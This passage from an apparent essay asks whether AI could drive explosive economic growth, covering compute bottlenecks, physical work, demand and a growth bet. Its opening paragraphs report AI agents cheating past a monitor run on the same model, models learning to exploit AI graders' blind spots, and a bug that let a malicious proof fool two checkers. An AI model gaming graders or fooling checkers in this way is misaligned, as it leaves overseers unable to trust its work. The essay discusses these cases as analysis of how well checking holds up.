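Many firms will probably use the same model, or a closely related one, to do the work and to check it. In Chen and colleagues' study, both the agents and the monitor that read their code for rule-breaking ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The 2.4% cheating rate includes only the cheating they detected, so it leaves out any trick that neither the model nor the researchers would recognize as cheating.

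Even independent checkers give less protection against a system that is trying to pass than against innocent mistakes. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, and an innocent mistake would have been very unlikely to get past both programs. But nanoda had recently had an unrelated bug, and the researcher who discovered the kernel bug showed that one false proof could exploit both.

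Training can unintentionally push AI systems toward this kind of behavior. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If that is right, the errors in its work will tend to be the ones AI graders miss, and the 20% miss rate in the example would be too low. This is one commentator's impression of a new model, but training any system against an AI grader rewards it for finding the grader's blind spots.

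### Will more work become checkable?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because "correlated blind spots propagate". By the table's figures, a firm that used three checkers and assumed they were independent would expect to miss 0.8% of errors but would actually miss 10.1%, nearly 13 times as many. The warning applies to AI systems that judge one another's work, but it has little bearing on Lean's kernel, which applies fixed rules that people can inspect.

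The natural reply is that more work will come to resemble mathematics. Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They describe AI as expanding the range of measurable work by turning things that nobody used to record into data. They also observe that the first popular AI products were in areas such as chat, images and short code, where a user can judge the result in seconds. As automatic checks spread, work that now takes an expert days to assess could also become quick to judge.

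New checks cost human time too, but people pay that cost once. If experts spend F hours building a check, and it remains valid for N pieces of work, then

review hours per piece = F/N

A check that takes 1,000 hours to build and covers a million pieces of work takes 3.6 seconds of human time per piece. If it covers only 100 pieces before the work changes, it takes ten hours per piece, and reading the work would often be quicker. Automatic checking, like sampling, therefore suits routine work better than research, although a good measure can sometimes serve many research projects, as public safety tests did for Chen and colleagues.

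AI systems could also build the checks, but someone would then have to decide whether the checks were right. In Axiom's project, AI saved human time by writing the definitions in the statement of the classification, but people still have to read those 5,600 lines to be sure what the agents proved. The reading is a tiny fraction of the work, and it would become a limit only if the number of new statements grew as fast as the number of chips.

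It is hard to say how much of the economy already has a cheap automatic check. Jones and Tonetti's figures give a very rough range, with software at about 2% of the US economy and all work at computers at about a third of national income. Much of that third is work such as negotiation, planning and advice, which no program can grade, and even software has requirements that tests do not cover. The share is probably well below a third, though factory sensors also inspect some physical goods.

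The share of research that AI can automate matters more to the feedback loops behind explosive growth than the share of the economy it can automate. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, automating between a fifth and a third of hardware research could be enough for explosive growth, depending on the returns to that research. Parts of that work have good automatic checks. For example, engineers can simulate a chip design before anyone manufactures it. But a simulation can't confirm that a new material will survive years of use or that a factory can produce it reliably, or show which chip is worth designing.

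## Would compute-scaled labor be enough?

If AI work needed no human review, usable AI labor would rise in step with the stock of chips. But researchers would still have to run experiments, factories would need physical work, and somebody would have to buy what the economy produced. Any of these could hold back growth, however many AI workers there were.

### Experiments need chips too

Researchers have to train models to test a new way of training them, and this takes computing power. If the stock of chips is fixed, a larger staff of AI researchers will have more ideas but no more capacity to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much this matters. Their model combines cognitive labor with computing power for experiments, assumes that AI can fully replace human researchers, and keeps the number of chips fixed.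 In this model, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers but does not increase the computing power available for experiments.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. In the table, λ/β denotes the returns to software research, as before, and γ is the weight of computing power in research.

| Elasticity | Condition for software progress to explode |
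|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ/β is above 1/(1−γ) |
| Below 1 | β is below zero |

If the elasticity is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

They estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimizes its costs uses more computing power per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, and the larger this shift, the higher the elasticity. Computing power got much cheaper, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would make labor a good substitute for computing power.

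Their other specification counts experiments instead of computing power. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need tests close to the size of the largest current models, and those tests keep getting bigger. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

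The same history can support both answers. Suppose a company's staff and wages stay the same while computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and the company uses 100 times as much of it for both training and research. Each near-frontier experiment now takes 100 times as much computing power, at a tenth of the price per unit.

| What the company buys for research | Price | Quantity | Implied elasticity |
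|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10 times lower | 100 times higher | 2 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 10 times higher | Unchanged | 0 |

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. After the growth of training is removed, the second estimate therefore depends only on how the number of employees changed with wages and chip prices. The employee counts also include product and operations staff, and there are only 27 observations. Counting experiments seems closer to how AI research works, but the data for it are worse.

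The best optimistic reply is that better researchers need smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Whitfill and Wu hold this advantage constant, but AI researchers might keep improving it. The condition for an explosion would then resemble the one for human reviewers. With returns to software research of 2, each doubling of software quality would have to shrink the smallest useful experiment by about 30%. That could happen for a while, but experiments probably stop being informative once the models are too small.

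An economy can also build more chips, which allows more experiments as long as the largest training runs grow more slowly than the chip supply. Companies can choose how large to make those runs. A shortage of experiments is therefore most damaging to a software-only explosion, which Davidson and colleagues estimate is right at the threshold even with complete automation. It is less of an obstacle to a loop that includes chip production, but that loop can't run faster than companies can build chip factories.

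### Work that needs hands

Restrepo's conclusion that AI will eventually do all essential work depends on the assumption that every task takes a finite amount of computation. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) changes this assumption for physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects, often take far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics.

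Bara gives an example with one cognitive task and one physical task. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 operations for the cognitive task and 10^21 for the physical one. The economy's computers can initially perform 10^22 operations a year, and this capacity grows by 22% a year. AI can take over all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

These dates depend on an apparent mistake in the units. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing power at about 10^22 operations a second, but the example uses 10^22 a year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting for this cuts the time to automate physical work from 92 years to about six. The correction also gives the economy three million times the computing power it needs for all its cognitive work. That is unrealistic, so other inputs must be wrong too. For example, there are only 500,000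 workers. With the 165 million in the US labor force, automating physical work would take about 35 years.

The gap between the two dates is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the starting computing power or the number of workers:

delay in years = ln(cost of physical work ÷ cost of cognitive work) / ln(yearly growth factor of computing power)

By the computing requirements in Bara's introduction, physical work takes between 100 and 10 million times as much compute as cognitive work. The example uses the top of that range, and its 22% growth is far below the recent trend of more than tripling each year.

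| Cost of physical work relative to cognitive work | Delay if computing power grows 22% a year | Delay if it grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 times | 46 years | 8 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 14 years |

Computing power probably can't keep tripling for long, so the true delay could be much longer than the figures in the last column. Companies would also have to build robots, which the calculation leaves out. But the human brain does both kinds of work with the 10^15 operations a second that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, while physical work in the example takes nearly 300 times as many. Robot software as efficient as the brain would remove much of the gap.

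A finite cost can only delay automation, but Bara also considers an essential physical task that no machine can ever do. If physical and cognitive work have equal weight and the amount of human work stays fixed, computing power must grow 69% a year for output to grow 30%. Diminishing returns would make that increasingly hard to pay for. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for hyperbolic growth would require human physical work to have a weight below about 0.32, unless progress in chips compensated for a higher weight. If the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work were below one, output would have a ceiling.

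Physical production still limits growth after robots can do the work, because factories take time to build more factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* responds to this objection by calculating the fastest growth that present-day production methods could sustain. It finds that the US economy would need several years to shift from services and consumer goods toward mining and heavy manufacturing. The calculation assumes that production methods don't improve, so its growth rate is conservative if AI improves them.

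### From capable AI to a faster economy

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich a growth rate would make people before choosing it. Their baseline is growth of 4% to 5% a year despite the explosion in AI capabilities. The table extends their arithmetic.

| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
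| 10% | 4 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Most people would probably call a doubling in 15 years a boom, but it takes annual growth of only 4.7%. This comparison is a useful check on casual forecasts, but it can't rule out faster growth, since today's incomes would have seemed just as implausible to people before the Industrial Revolution.

Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

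1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI can produce.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, making technology advance explosively.

If the five were independent and each had a 60% chance of being true, there would be only an 8% chance that all of them were true. But they are not independent, since AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. The last one is also not strictly necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu get growth of 30% from an expanding AI workforce alone, with technology held constant.

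Moll and Imas also argue that adding AI to the economy is different from adding a million workers. The difference seems to follow from the second and third assumptions. A million new people could take up every kind of job, including nursing and plumbing, and would spend their wages on everything from food to haircuts, whereas a million AI workers would do only the kinds of work AI can do and would have no wages to spend. This difference would shrink if AI could also run robots and start companies. It would then be more like a growing population, which expands many industries at once, although the AI's owners would still decide how to spend the income.

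Adoption is the most immediate obstacle. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI use is growing rapidly but that most US firms use it lightly or not at all. Its effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far. This is weak evidence about the 2030s, because they completed most of the analysis in June 2026 and even a fast-spreading technology can take years to show up in national figures.

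Optimists reply that AI doesn't have to spread to every job. In simulations with the *GATE* model, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, but that growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70% of them. The model's default settings imply an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which would make the surge in growth smaller. Delays in investment seem to matter less, since Erdil and Besiroglu find that predicted growth falls only slightly even if new AI workers come into use a few years after firms pay for them.

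### What people would buy

Even a fully automated industry adds little to growth if people spend little on its products. Suppose output of automated goods grows by 50% a year and output of everything else stays flat. Total output grows by about 30% if automated goods account for 60% of spending, but by only 5% if they account for 10%. As automated goods get cheaper, their share of spending may fall.

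*What will be scarce?*, an essay on Imas's blog, predicts that spending will move to a "relational sector", where part of a product's value comes from the person who provides it. Imas gave a similar answer on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Live performance and some kinds of care are plausible examples. Better AI can't relieve a shortage of people in this sector, because replacing them would remove part of what customers want.

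Erdil and Besiroglu think critics who cite a preference for human-made products often underestimate AI that could flexibly do nearly any job. Their argument is persuasive for software or furniture, where buyers mostly care about the result, but less so for a concert. A stronger reply is that output includes investment as well as consumption. Few people care whether a person built a power station, so growth could remain very fast while the economy spent a large share of its income on building more machines.

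But firms need a reason to keep building them. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation raises the share of output going to investment and shrinks the consumer market that rewards AI innovation. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives a simple example. Workers use their employers' nets and ladders to catch fish and harvest coconuts, and spend all their wages on both. The employers already eat as much as they want. If fishing is automated, fish becomes cheaper and workers can move to harvesting coconuts. If that is then automated too, the workers have no wages to spend, and the employers have little reason to produce more than they can eat.

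Real owners want more than fish and coconuts, and they can save. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which growth takes one rate or the other depending on how saving responds to automation. Governments could also support demand by taxing the owners and giving the money to everyone else, or by spreading ownership of the machines.

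Investors have not been discouraged so far. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI investment and industry forecasts are consistent with a cumulative 5 to 58 percentage points of additional US growth by 2030. The top of that range would mean total growth of well over 10% a year. The range is so wide that it mainly shows how uncertain the outcome is. Investors can be wrong, but firms are at least willing to build before the demand exists.

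Cyberattacks would reduce growth by destroying capital or making it unusable. In the earlier example where investment alone produced growth of 36% a year, attacks that destroyed an extra 5% of the capital stock each year would reduce growth to 31%. The damage would have to be several times as large to reduce growth to normal rates. AI can strengthen defenses, but a single attack on power grids or chip factories could still set the economy back by years.

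### Supplies, precedents and a bet

The second assumption also concerns shortages of materials and equipment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists argued that supplies of energy and chips limit how fast the economy can grow, and that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take many years to build. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that survey respondents expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 even if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030.

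Erdil and Besiroglu complain that arguments about bottlenecks rarely come with numbers. A shortage that prevents growth of 100% a year might still allow 30%, so the size of the limit matters more than its existence. But optimists also need to estimate how quickly an automated economy could expand its mines, power grids and chip factories.

Several economists in the survey also noted that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu answers that countries catching up with richer ones have grown that fast many times. Those countries had technology to copy and foreign machines to buy, which the richest countries lack. But the comparison is still relevant, because an economy with plenty of AI workers could also grow for a while by building more of the factories it already knows how to build.

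Moll has bet on slow growth, under terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. AI systems are not counted as part of the population.

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
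|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these odds, the two sides break even if the chance of fast growth is 20%, so Moll could think the chance was 10% and still consider it a good bet. A win for MacAskill would not establish that growth had become explosive, because he needs only one year of 15% growth, and 15% is half the usual threshold. A temporary surge without a research loop could be enough for him to win.

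### Which limits delay growth and which prevent it

A shortage of some input can prevent growth from accelerating, rather than just delay it, only if the input remains essential and the economy can never produce more of it.

| Limit | Why it may only cause a delay | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | The economy can build more chips | The experiments needed grow as fast as the supply of chips |
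| Physical work | Computing power and robots get cheaper | Machines can never do some essential task |
| Slow adoption | Firms reorganize, or new firms replace them | Laws keep people in essential jobs |
| Energy and factories | Robots can build more of both | Land or minerals run short and nothing can replace them |
| Weak demand | Governments redistribute income, or owners invest it | Owners neither spend nor invest the extra income |
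| Cyberattacks | Defenses improve | Damage grows as fast as the economy |
| Products people want from other people | Spending on them may stay small | They take up most spending |

Slow adoption, construction times and costly robots look like delays. A 15-year delay would be enough for Moll to win the bet but would still leave most of the century for growth to explode. Delays can also add up, because an economy that lacks power stations and robots may have to build the power stations before it can run the robot factories.

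A preference for human company is harder to overcome, because investment and research do little to increase the number of people. This preference could keep measured growth low even while the output of machines and medicines grew explosively.
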